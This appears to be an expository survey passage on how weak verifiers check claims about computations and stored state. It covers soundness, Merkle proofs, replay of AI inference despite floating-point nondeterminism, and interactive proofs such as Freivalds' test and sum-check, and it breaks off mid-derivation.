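# How limited verifiers check claims about a system's state, and what their acceptance guarantees

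## What it means to check a claim about a system's state

In computer science, a verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a claim about a computation or stored data. The term can also mean the person or company that runs the procedure. The prover makes the claim and supplies evidence for it, and the verifier must allow for the possibility that the prover is dishonest. The prover usually has more resources, such as a data centre, a database or an AI model, while the verifier may have only a phone.

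In the 1980s, theorists began studying how a weak computer could check the work of a more powerful one. In 1991, László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy described a single reliable PC monitoring a group of supercomputers whose hardware and software might be faulty. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, noted that this situation became common once people began renting computers by the hour. A student who rents a hundred machines for a genome analysis may not be able to tell from the answer whether a misconfigured server or a corrupted disk has affected it.

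*State of the Art Report*, a survey of the field by Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), defines the task as one in which a verifier specifies a computation and a prover returns an output with some evidence. The verifier must decide whether the output really came from that computation, with much less effort than running it would take. The survey distinguishes this from program verification, which compares a program with a specification of what it ought to do. Even a perfect check that a program ran as written does not show that the program is free of bugs.

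Two claims serve as examples from here on. A ledger operator says an account holds 500 coins. An AI company says "this reply came from the model with commitment c", where c is a short string the company published earlier to commit itself to one model.

### State, and the limits of a verifier

A system's state is everything that determines how it will respond next. *Merkling in Ethereum* (Buterin, 2015) describes the state of Ethereum, a public ledger that also runs programs, as a map from addresses to account records. Each record lists a balance, a transaction counter, any program code attached to the account and the data that code has stored. An AI model's state includes its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and the settings around them, such as the hidden instructions that the operator puts before a user's message. Two services with identical weights but different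 hidden instructions are in different states, so they can answer the same message differently.

A verifier can be more limited than the prover in several ways. It may lack the time to rerun the computation or the memory to hold the input. Some of the protocols that Walfish and Blumberg survey suit a verifier that reads its input once, as a stream, without storing it. A verifier may also lack the data, as a Bitcoin light client does when it downloads an 80-byte header for each block of transactions but not the transactions. Or it may lack access to part of the state because the prover keeps that part secret.

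These shortages don't always occur together. A phone can read any record in a public ledger but could not process all of them. A regulator might have a large computing cluster but no right to see a company's model weights, and more hardware would not give it that access.

### From a claim to a statement

Before anyone can check a claim, someone has to turn it into a statement, the exact mathematical sentence that the verifier will accept or reject. ZKProof's *ZkpComRef 0.3*, a community reference on cryptographic proofs, illustrates the step with a buyer who must be at least 18. Write the birthdate as year Y1, month M1 and day D1, and today's date as Y2, M2 and D2. The claim becomes a choice of three conditions:

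- Y2 > Y1 + 18, or
- Y2 = Y1 + 18 and M2 > M1, or
- Y2 = Y1 + 18, M2 = M1 and D2 ≥ D1.

The buyer must also hold a certificate in which a recognised authority has signed that birthdate, since otherwise any invented date would do.

The instance, written x, is the part that both sides know, here today's date and the authority's public key. The witness, written w, is the data that makes the statement true, here the birthdate and the signed certificate, and it is often secret. A relation R defines which pairs (x, w) match, and the statement is that there is a w such that (x, w) belongs to R. Everything that follows concerns statements of this kind. Whether a statement captures the claim that people had in mind is a separate question.

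### Completeness and soundness

A useful verifier accepts true statements and rejects false ones. Neither property is enough alone, because a procedure could accept every true statement by accepting everything, or reject every false one by rejecting everything.

Katz, in *Introduction to (Zero-Knowledge) Proofs*, gives the standard definitions. Let V be the verifier, which may toss coins as it works, and P the honest prover. Write ⟨P, V⟩(x) = 1 for the event that V accepts x after exchanging messages with P. Completeness is the condition

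if x is true, then Pr[⟨P, V⟩(x) = 1] = 1,

and soundness is the condition

if x is false, then for every prover P′, Pr[⟨P′, V⟩(x) = 1] ≤ 2^−λ.

The designers choose the security parameter λ, and the bound 2^−λ is the soundness error. At λ = 40, the verifier accepts a false statement at most about once in a trillion attempts. Because the second condition holds for every prover, it covers cheating strategies that nobody has yet thought of, and the verifier does not need a list of possible faults.

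The bound applies to a single attempt, which matters when λ is small. At λ = 10 the soundness error is 1 in 1,024. If a prover can try the same false statement a thousand times, and the verifier tosses fresh coins each time, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds can be as high as about 62 per cent.

Cryptographers call a system a proof only if its soundness holds against provers with unlimited computing power. If soundness holds only against provers with realistic computing power, the system is an argument. Thaler (2022) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist in an argument, but finding one would take an impractical amount of computation. Much of what people casually call a proof is an argument, including the most common way of checking a balance.

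### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

That method starts from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes. The function should be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Such pairs must exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs, so the protection depends entirely on how hard they are to find.

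A hash can serve as a commitment, a short string that fixes a larger piece of data. Katz lists two properties of commitments. Binding means the sender cannot later open the commitment to two different values, and hiding means the receiver learns nothing about the value from the commitment alone. Collision resistance makes the hash binding, but hashing a value by itself may not hide it. If the value is a balance between 0 and 1,000,000, anyone can hash all the candidates and see which one matches, so a sender who wants secrecy hashes the balance together with a long random string.

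With a Merkle tree, an operator can commit to a whole ledger and a customer can check one balance without having all of it. If the operator hashed the ledger as one file, the customer would need the entire file. For a ledger of 2^20 accounts, a little over a million, the operator hashes each account record, then hashes the results in pairs, which leaves 2^19 hashes, and keeps pairing. After 20 rounds of pairing, one hash remains, the root, which the operator publishes.

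To show a customer one balance, the operator sends the account record and 20 further hashes, namely the neighbour that the customer needs for the pairing at each level. The customer hashes the record, combines the result with the first neighbour and hashes again, and repeats this up to the top. If the final value equals the published root, the customer accepts. The 20 hashes take up 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, and the customer computes 21 hashes where rebuilding the tree would take about two million. Doubling the number of accounts adds 32 bytes. (Ethereum's own tree is more elaborate, because accounts come and go all the time and the root must not depend on the order of the updates.)

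A passing branch should convince the customer because an operator who could produce two for the same position, one with a balance of 500 and one with a balance of 5, would have found a collision in the hash function. The two calculations start from different records and end at the same root, so at some level the hash function must have given the same output for different inputs. Cheating is therefore at least as hard as finding a collision. The argument also requires that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, prevents this by putting one marker byte in front of entries and a different one in front of paired hashes.

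The customer has established that the record belongs to this root, but not that the root is correct or current. An operator could invent a million balances, build a well-formed tree over them and issue branches that pass the check. An operator could also issue branches from an honest tree that is a week old. The IETF specification therefore makes the conclusion depend on a match with the "true root". Buterin likewise assumes that the user already knows and trusts the root, for example because enough trusted parties have signed it.

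A client can check parts of the history that led to a root. If everyone agrees on a starting root S, the next root S′ is correct when applying the next batch of transactions to the state that S commits to gives the state that S′ commits to. Buterin shows how to check a single transaction this way. The server sends every record that the transaction touches, with its branch, and the client runs the transaction on those records alone. This takes little work for one transaction, but a ledger with years of history has a great many, and a client that wants to trust today's root needs some assurance about each one.

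### The model behind a reply

The AI company's claim fits the same mould. Suppose that c is a hash of the model's weights and settings, W. The instance consists of c, the prompt, the reply and a string r of random numbers, and the statement is:

there is a W such that Hash(W) = c and Run(W, prompt, r) = reply.

The statement includes the string r because language models usually pick each word partly by chance. Under ordinary sampling, almost any model could produce almost any reply with some tiny probability, so a statement that left r open, or let the company choose it afterwards, would rule out very little.

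A Merkle branch is much less useful here than it was for the ledger. The company could arrange the weights in a tree and open a few of them, but computing each word of a reply uses a large share of the weights, and opening a few doesn't check that computation. The customer needs evidence about a run of the model as well as about a stored record, and often must get it without seeing W.

Proving that "there is a W" does not prove that the AI company knows one. Thaler gives the example of Alice, who publishes the hash of her password and later wants to show that she is the person who published it. Some string with that hash may well exist anyway, so proving its existence would not identify her, and she has to show that she knows such a string. The AI company is in a similar position with c. As with the ledger's root, a successful check ties the reply to c, but the customer still needs some other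 reason to think that c belongs to the advertised model.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Witnesses have to come from somewhere, and a quick way of checking one is no help in finding it. The class NP makes this precise. In Katz's definition, a set of statements L is in NP if there is a verifier V that tosses no coins, runs in time polynomial in the length of x (bounded by a fixed power of that length), and satisfies

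x is in L if and only if there is a π with V(x, π) = 1.

The string π is called a certificate, or witness. A statement has a certificate that passes exactly when it is true, so the soundness error is zero.

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given 300 names, a checker can verify that they are all friends by looking up 44,850 pairs. Without the names, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups for that to be feasible. An honest prover in such a case must already have the witness, here the list of names, or some special way to get it.

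The P versus NP question is whether problems of this kind are hard to solve or have a fast method that nobody has found. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and most researchers believe it is smaller than NP. The question was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved that two related classes, VP and VNP, differ, settling a 1979 conjecture, but the implications for P and NP are unclear. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

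Whether P = NP also matters for commitments, because a collision is easy to check once found. A practical algorithm showing that P = NP would find collisions, so commitments would no longer be binding. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could be true while existing programs solve the cases people care about, so even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that SHA-256 is collision-resistant. Confidence in a particular hash function rests on years of failed attacks.

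A more immediate drawback of NP certificates for a weak verifier is their length. The obvious certificate that a program gives a particular output on a particular input is a record of every step of the run, and reading it takes as much work as running the program. Walfish and Blumberg want a verifier that does far less work than reading the certificate would take, and they observe that randomness makes this possible.

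### What the verifier assumes

Randomness is one way to work within a verifier's limits. There are others, and each requires assumptions. In a forum note on a general proof type, Anoma, a blockchain project, suggests letting each verifier specify which assumptions it is willing to make. It defines an assumption as a belief that a implies b. For one verifier, a might be "this party has signed the statement" and b "the statement is true"; for another, a might be a conjecture in mathematics and b the soundness of a proof system. Two customers can therefore receive the same 640 bytes and the same signed root and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake, because only one takes the operator's signature as a reason to believe the root.

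Six methods cover most of what verifiers do in practice. A verifier can repeat the computation, which requires little trust in the prover, but it then has to do all of the work, or only a sample if it assumes that errors are frequent enough to appear in one. In an interactive proof, it asks the prover random questions and relies on the prover being unable to predict them. With a succinct argument, it checks one short string and assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the prover to solve. If the argument is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing except that the statement is true. The verifier can also let two provers dispute each other's answers and check only the step on which they disagree, assuming that at least one of them is honest. It can accept an attestation backed by stake, which is signed by parties who lose a deposit if someone shows it to be false, assuming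 that the deposit is worth more to them than the lie. Finally, it can accept a hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software it is running, and trust the chip's maker.

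## Repeating the computation

The most direct way to check a computation is to run it again and compare the results. People who favour this method point out that it doesn't rely on a conjecture that some mathematical problem is hard, or on an outside party to vouch for anything. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, a verifier who repeats the whole computation rejects every false output, even from a prover with unlimited computing power, so the soundness error is zero. The verifier must still trust its own machine and its own copy of the program, as it must with every other method.

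In *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)*, Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues (2025) treat full repetition as the baseline that methods requiring less computation must improve on. The "proof" is the result itself, which the verifier checks by recomputing it, so paying another party to run the computation saves the verifier no work.

### Full nodes

Public ledgers depend on full nodes, computers that each keep their own copy of the ledger's state and re-execute every block of transactions. When a new block arrives, an Ethereum node starts from the state it already holds, checks the signature on each transaction, runs the transactions in order and updates the accounts. It then computes the root of the new state and compares it with the root in the block's header. If the two differ, the node rejects the block, whoever produced it.

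Someone whose node has re-executed the ledger from its first block knows that the root follows from the rules and the full list of transactions, which a Merkle branch alone could not show. An operator who invents a million balances cannot get such a node to accept them, because no valid sequence of transactions leads to them. Re-execution does not show which of two valid histories the rest of the network has adopted, so a ledger needs a separate procedure for that. The node would also accept a forged signature that satisfied the ledger's rules, but re-execution does not add that weakness.

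A full node's resource requirements limit who can run one. Every full node repeats the same work, so the ledger can grow only as fast as an ordinary node can process it. This is partly why Bitcoin and Ethereum limit the size of each block or the computation it contains. Even with these limits, an Ethereum node needs a permanent connection and a fast disk with room for a terabyte or more, which rules out a phone. Many new nodes save time by downloading a recent state instead of re-executing years of old blocks, so their owners rely on other people to have checked everything before that point.

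A verifier also needs access to the transactions to re-execute them. Anyone can download a public ledger's transactions, but if an exchange keeps its transactions private, its customers cannot re-execute them, however powerful their hardware.

### Checking a sample

A verifier that cannot repeat everything can repeat parts chosen at random. Suppose a computation has many steps, the prover has recorded the state before and after each one, and a fraction f of the steps are wrong. The verifier picks a step at random and reruns it. With probability 1 − f it has picked a correct step and finds nothing. If it makes k independent picks, all of them miss with probability (1 − f)^k, so

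Pr[the verifier finds a bad step] = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 1% and k = 300, this comes to about 95 per cent. The total number of steps does not appear in the formula, so for the same f, 300 checks work as well on ten million steps as on ten thousand. But if only one step in a million is wrong, 300 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding an error, and the verifier would need about three million checks to reach 95 per cent.

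The prover must commit to its recorded states before it learns which steps the verifier will check, or it could compute only those steps correctly. It can make this commitment, for example, by publishing a Merkle root over all the states.

Sampling is poor protection for a ledger, where one false step can be enough. An operator might credit itself with a million coins in one transaction and process every later transaction correctly. All the later states would be wrong, yet only one step in the record would fail a check. (If a second prover has the correct record, bisection can find that step without luck, which is how a protocol called Verde handles disputes over machine learning.)

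An AI company that swaps in a cheaper model to save money is easier to catch than one that alters a single reply to a customer, because it saves little unless it cheats often. Suppose an auditor reruns one reply in 10,000, chosen at random. The auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 30,000 dishonest replies, but only a 0.01 per cent chance of catching a single altered reply.

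Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, turns the formula round to ask what a clean record implies. If a provider has passed n checks, the bound on the share of divergent replies is

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n),

where α is the risk of error that the verifier accepts. For n = 300 and α = 5%, the bound is about 1 per cent. Had the true share been higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. This is weaker than a 95 per cent probability that the provider is honest, and it leaves room for three thousand bad replies among 300,000.

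SPEX applies sampling to computations in general. The prover hashes its intermediate results and enters them in a Bloom filter, a compact array of bits for testing membership. A lookup always succeeds for an item in the filter, and occasionally succeeds for one that is not there. In Dallachiesa and colleagues' example, the prover must add up the primes at a list of positions, such as the first, second and tenth. The verifier picks a share δ of the positions, computes those primes itself and looks each of them up. A prover that guessed some of the primes risks a failed lookup. To prevent the prover from filling the filter so that every lookup succeeds, the verifier first tries random hashes and rejects a filter that accepts too many of them.

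A prover could still compute every prime correctly and report a false total. To catch that, the verifier reruns the whole task on a share δ of all requests and compares the totals. With either check, the verifier's computation grows in proportion to the share it repeats. Dallachiesa and colleagues call δ the confidence level, but it is also the probability of detecting a single false total, so 95 per cent confidence about one request requires rerunning 95 per cent of requests. The protocol takes little computation if the verifier accepts a small δ, or if cheating is frequent. Dallachiesa and colleagues published code for the protocol but no measured detection rates.

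### Why AI computations resist exact replay

All of this assumes that repeating a computation honestly gives the same result. For AI models it often does not, because of the way computers round numbers.

Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. In the common 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 10^16 are 2 apart, so 10^16 + 1 rounds back to 10^16. The order of addition therefore changes the answer:

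- (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0
- (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

AI models usually run in shorter formats, where rounding begins at much smaller whole numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

To produce one token (a word or part of a word), a model adds up very large numbers of products, and a graphics chip, or GPU, divides these sums among its cores. Outputs vary mainly because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides the sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the popular explanation, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause, since a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times returns identical bits each time.

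*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. When a request is alone, one core computes a + b, another computes c + d, and the chip adds the two results. When four requests arrive together, each core takes a whole request and adds a, b, c and d in turn. The rounding in one customer's reply therefore depends on how many other customers are using the service at that moment, and a later auditor cannot recreate those conditions without a record of them.

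The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can determine which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, and the model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A verifier that required an exact match would therefore have rejected many replies from an honest provider.

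### The cost of deterministic inference

One way to make inference (running a trained model) repeatable is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used such batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the batch-invariant kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version.

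Some later measurements showed larger losses. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which eleven requests shared a batch and only one needed a repeatable reply, but all eleven had to use the slower kernels, and total output fell by 56 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74 per cent. Their system, CoRun, keeps the ordinary kernels and fixes the shape of the work by processing each prompt alone and then padding the batch to a constant size, which was 256 places in their tests. Its output was 15 to 324 per cent higher than with batch-invariant kernels, but it is wasteful when few requests are active.

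Other teams report much smaller slowdowns. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a Chinese model of that name, describes its deterministic kernels as having "minimal performance overhead", and *EigenAI* (2026) reports a latency increase of about 1.8 per cent. The most recent figures come from *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which observes that many fast kernels already add in a fixed order and that results vary because of how the software chooses among them. Detent fixes in advance the few values that choice depends on. On two models of 30 and 70 billion parameters, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token. The built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

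These tests used different models, chips and workloads, and some measured delay while others measured total output, so their percentages are not directly comparable. They still suggest that most of the early slowdown came from unoptimised kernels rather than from repeatability itself. Detent's low figures also depend on tuning for the workload. With settings tuned for another type of traffic, serving could take about four times as long.

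A system's deterministic mode can still produce mismatches when something other than batch size changes. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang under such changes. On the model Gemma 3 4B, every configuration produced some mismatches in each of the four kinds of test. One kind is especially relevant to verifiers. A provider generates a reply token by token, but a verifier who already has the reply can feed it through the model in a single pass, which processes three to five times as many tokens per second. On Llama 3.1 8B, one configuration of SGLang's deterministic mode matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between these two methods, while the other configurations matched in all of them. Qin and colleagues also built an engine that matched in all 5,488 of their comparisons, though it is slower than SGLang's deterministic modes.

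Exact replay also requires the verifier to match the provider's setup. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical replies only on the same hardware and software, with the model divided among GPUs in the same way. A verifier with a different type of chip has to tolerate small differences between its results and the provider's.

### Accepting small differences

Tolerating rounding errors may let a dishonest provider cheat undetected. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) look for a part of the computation where honest rounding errors are small and the effects of cheating are large. They use activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce each token, and keep only the large ones because rounding disturbs small ones most.

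After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and encodes their positions and values in a polynomial. This fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, whereas the full activations for 32 tokens would take up 262 kilobytes. The verifier runs the prompt and the reply through the model in one pass, finds the same activations and compares them with the fingerprint. Each activation is a floating-point number, with an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its digits. The verifier rejects the reply if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

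Across different GPUs and software, honest runs produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. A hidden instruction to praise tacos in every reply produced at least 67, and a different model at least 125. The method classified every case correctly, but Ong and colleagues had chosen the thresholds after looking at error statistics from these experiments, so the perfect score is weaker evidence about cases they did not try. They expect the method to have more trouble with 8-bit arithmetic, small changes to a prompt and light fine-tuning (brief further training of a finished model).

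A more basic gap in TOPLOC is that a provider can write the reply with a small model, run the large model over the finished text once, and submit the large model's fingerprints. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that fingerprints of this kind show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

Karvonen and colleagues close the gap with the random seed, the number from which a program derives all its random choices. In a common method of choosing tokens, the program gives each candidate token i the score

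z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i,

where ℓ_i is the model's own rating of the token (its logit), g_i is random noise, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise counts. The token with the highest score wins. A verifier with the same seed gets the same noise, so it can work out which token should have won. If the provider's token is a different one, the verifier records the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0.01 looks like rounding, while a gap of 3 does not. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs, in which more than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly.

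This test, Token-DiFR, needed 300 tokens to detect a model that stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, a common way to save memory. Its detection score was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Detecting subtler savings took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On one of the three models, the test could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when verifier and provider used the same setup, but not when the honest runs came from several types of GPU. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and detects the 4-bit model within two tokens, but like TOPLOC it does not check how the provider chose the tokens.

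The seed also makes cheating harder, because without it a verifier can only check whether the tokens are about as probable as they should be. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that simpler test by adjusting the temperature of a degraded model until its average looked right, but Token-DiFR still detected the substitution. However, these detection rates cover only the kinds of cheating the researchers tried, and no approximate replay method discussed here has a soundness bound that holds for every prover. The right tolerance also differs between models. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that the repeatability of their outputs varied 5.8-fold.

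### Replaying training

A verifier can also try to replay the training that produced a model's weights. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves copies of the weights during training and records the data used between one copy and the next. The verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training steps and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy, since rounding differences rule out requiring an exact match. Within two years, researchers including some of the original team had shown how a developer could pass the check without doing the recorded training.

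Later work has mainly used proof-of-learning as a starting point for other designs, including blockchain schemes that add payments and penalties. Deterministic kernels may remove part of the original difficulty. Xin and colleagues replayed, bit for bit, the replies that a 70-billion-parameter model generated for its own further training, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes kernels that make training and inference agree exactly. A verifier with the same hardware and software could then require identical results, leaving a forger no tolerance to exploit.

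### What the verifier must have

The main objection to replay is that the verifier may lack the access it requires. To repeat an AI reply, a verifier needs the model's weights, the complete prompt with any hidden instructions, the random seed and the code that chooses the tokens. A customer of a company that keeps its model secret has only their own message and the reply. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot use their methods on such a model.

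Customers of services that run open models can more easily repeat the computation because they can download the weights. If they set the temperature to zero, they also don't need the random seed. But a provider that notices customers checking this way could run the advertised model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the customer to check the provider's computation without running the model. The customer hides three test tokens at random places in an encrypted prompt, and the provider runs the model without being able to read the prompt. The customer then compares the logits for the test tokens with a list that a trusted party computed beforehand. On the paper's distance measure, rounding differences between honest runs stayed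 below 11, while a single step of fine-tuning produced a difference of at least 471. The method requires the trusted party and public weights, and computing on encrypted prompts is slow. A provider that skipped a few tokens at random would usually miss the test tokens and go undetected, but it would save very little work.

Defenders of replay answer that the verifier does not have to be a customer. A company can give an auditor the weights, prompts and seeds under contract, and a treaty could require it to give them to an inspector. Because sampling works well against frequent cheating, the inspector would need only a small fraction of the company's computing power. The replay machine could be kept in the company's own data centre, with a strict limit on the data that leaves it. At 1,000 bits per second, a model with a trillion parameters of one byte each would take about 250 years to leak.

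Such a limit protects the weights much better than it protects short secrets. A description of a new training method, or a customer's question about an illness, would take only seconds or minutes to leak. The inspector also has to be sure that the machine does not report false matches, and the company has to be sure that it does not leak. A company that refuses this arrangement might instead supply zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of its replies, though each proof would take far more computation.

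When an auditor, rather than the customers, reruns the model, only the auditor can accept the result without trusting someone else. The customers have to trust the auditor, so the original argument for repetition holds for fewer people.

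## Interactive proofs

A verifier can check some computations without repeating any part of them by asking random questions that a dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power, is very unlikely to answer consistently. In the simplest example, the verifier makes only one random choice and never has to send it.

### Freivalds' test

Suppose a prover claims that the product of two n × n matrices, A and B, is C. The ordinary method of multiplying them takes about n^3 steps. The fastest known method takes roughly n^2.37 steps but is too complicated to be practical. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the claim in about n^2 steps. The verifier picks a random vector r (a list of n numbers), computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). For n = 10,000, the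 verifier multiplies pairs of numbers about 300 million times, compared with a trillion times for the ordinary method.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover sends a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If the verifier picks r = (2, 3), it computes A(Br) = (104, 236) and Cr = (104, 239), and rejects because they differ.

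To bound the error, let D = C − AB. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry somewhere, say in row i and column j. The prover escapes only if Dr is zero in every row, including row i, where

D_i1·r_1 + D_i2·r_2 + … + D_in·r_n = 0.

For any choice of the other entries of r, at most one value of r_j satisfies this equation. The soundness error is therefore at most 1/q if the verifier draws each entry of r from q possible values, and at most 1/2 if the entries are only 0 and 1. In the University of Washington course notes *Randomized Algorithms and Probabilistic Analysis*, the verifier repeats the test k times, which lowers the error to at most 1/2^k and takes about kn^2 steps.

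A verifier that recomputed 300 random entries of C would almost certainly miss one wrong entry among a hundred million. Freivalds' test has the same guaranteed probability of catching one wrong entry as a million, because every entry of C contributes to Cr. But the prover must fix C before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (2, 3), it could add 3 to the first entry of a row and subtract 2 from the second, and the changes would cancel in Cr. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a longstanding challenge to remove the randomness while staying faster than multiplication.

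Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in AI models, so the test could be useful for checking them, but it needs exact arithmetic, and ordinary rounding would make an honest prover fail. The verifier also has to receive all of C, even if C is only an intermediate result.

### The model

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, defined a model in which a verifier asks a prover a series of questions. The verifier tosses coins and runs in polynomial time, while the prover has unlimited computing power. Each question can depend on earlier answers and new coin tosses. Theorists often let the verifier err with probability up to 1/3 on both true and false statements, because repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict quickly reduces both error probabilities.

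When the verifier can ask questions, a prover can show things for which nobody knows a short certificate. Take two networks of n points, with lines joining some pairs of points. If the networks differ only in their points' labels, the prover can send the relabelling that turns one into the other. But if no relabelling works, ruling out all n! of them one by one would take far too long, as Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand (2026) point out in *Verification in ML*.

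An interactive proof avoids this problem. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels at random, and asks the prover which network it started from. If the networks differ in more than their labels, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they differ only in their labels, the shuffled copy reveals nothing about the coin toss, and even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time. If the verifier accepts only after 40 correct answers in a row, the soundness error is 2^−40.

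The verifier has to hide its coin tosses here. In Babai's version of the model, the prover sees each toss as soon as it happens, but cannot see future tosses. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that this makes little difference, because any interactive proof with hidden coins has a counterpart with public ones in which the verifier's work grows only polynomially.

Thaler explains why the model needs both randomness and interaction. If the verifier used no randomness, the prover could predict every question and send the whole conversation at once, which would be an NP certificate. If the verifier used randomness but received only one message, as in Freivalds' test, it could save time, but most researchers believe it could not check statements outside NP.

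### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol in 1990, and many later proof systems rely on it. A prover uses it to convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over every assignment of 0s and 1s to its variables. With v variables there are 2^v assignments, so the verifier cannot add up the values itself unless v is small.

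Thaler works through the polynomial

g(x1, x2, x3) = 2x1^3 + x1x3 + x2x3,

whose eight values add up to 12. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field F, a number system with finitely many elements. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, where results wrap round to 0 on reaching p. With p = 101, all the results below are small enough that nothing wraps.

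In round 1, the prover claims that the sum is 12. It then leaves x1 as an unknown, X, adds up g over the four combinations of x2 and x3, and sends the result:

2X^3 + (2X^3 + X) + 2X^3 + (2X^3 + X + 1) = 8X^3 + 2X + 1.

The verifier evaluates the polynomial at X = 0 and X = 1 and gets 1 and 11, which add up to 12, as they should. It then picks a random element of the field, say 2, and sends it to the prover. The polynomial equals 69 at X = 2, so the prover now has to show that g(2, x2, x3) adds up to 69 over the four remaining combinations of x2 and x3.

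In round 2, the prover leaves x2 unknown and sends 34 + X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 35, which sum to 69. The verifier picks 3, where the polynomial equals 37.

In round 3, the prover sends the polynomial 16 + 5X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 16 and 21, which sum to 37. The verifier picks 4, where the polynomial equals 36. No variables remain, so the verifier computes g(2, 3, 4) = 16 + 8 + 12 = 36 itself and accepts because the two values match.

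Now suppose that the prover claims a sum of 13. It cannot send the honest first message, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 12 and the verifier would reject at once. It has to send some other polynomial, such as 8X^3 + 3X + 1, whose values add up to 13. At X = 2 this equals 71, while the true sum over the remaining combinations is 69, so the prover has another false claim to defend. With the same random choices, the two conversations run as follows:

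| Round | Honest message | Dishonest message | Verifier picks | Honest value | Dishonest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X^3 + 2X + 1 | 8X^3 + 3X + 1 | 2 | 69 | 71 |
| 2 | 34 + X | 34 + 3X | 3 | 37 | 43 |
| 3 | 16 + 5X | 16 + 11X | 4 | 36 | 60 |

Every dishonest message passes the check on its values at 0 and 1. The verifier catches the lie only at the end, when it computes g(2, 3, 4) and gets 36 instead of the 60 the prover needs. Walfish and Blumberg compare the process to a lawyer questioning a witness, whose earlier answers limit what the witness can say next until a liar has no consistent answer left.

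The prover can still succeed by luck. If the verifier had picked 0 in round 1, the honest and dishonest polynomials would both have equalled 1. The prover's next claim would then have been true, so it could have answered honestly from there on and been accepted.

The soundness error is the probability of such luck. Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, agree at no more than d values, because their difference has at most d roots. (The verifier rejects any message of higher degree, since otherwise the prover could send a polynomial that agreed with the honest one almost everywhere.) In each round, then, a dishonest message agrees with the honest one at the verifier's random choice with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. A false claim survives only if this happens in at least one of the v rounds, so

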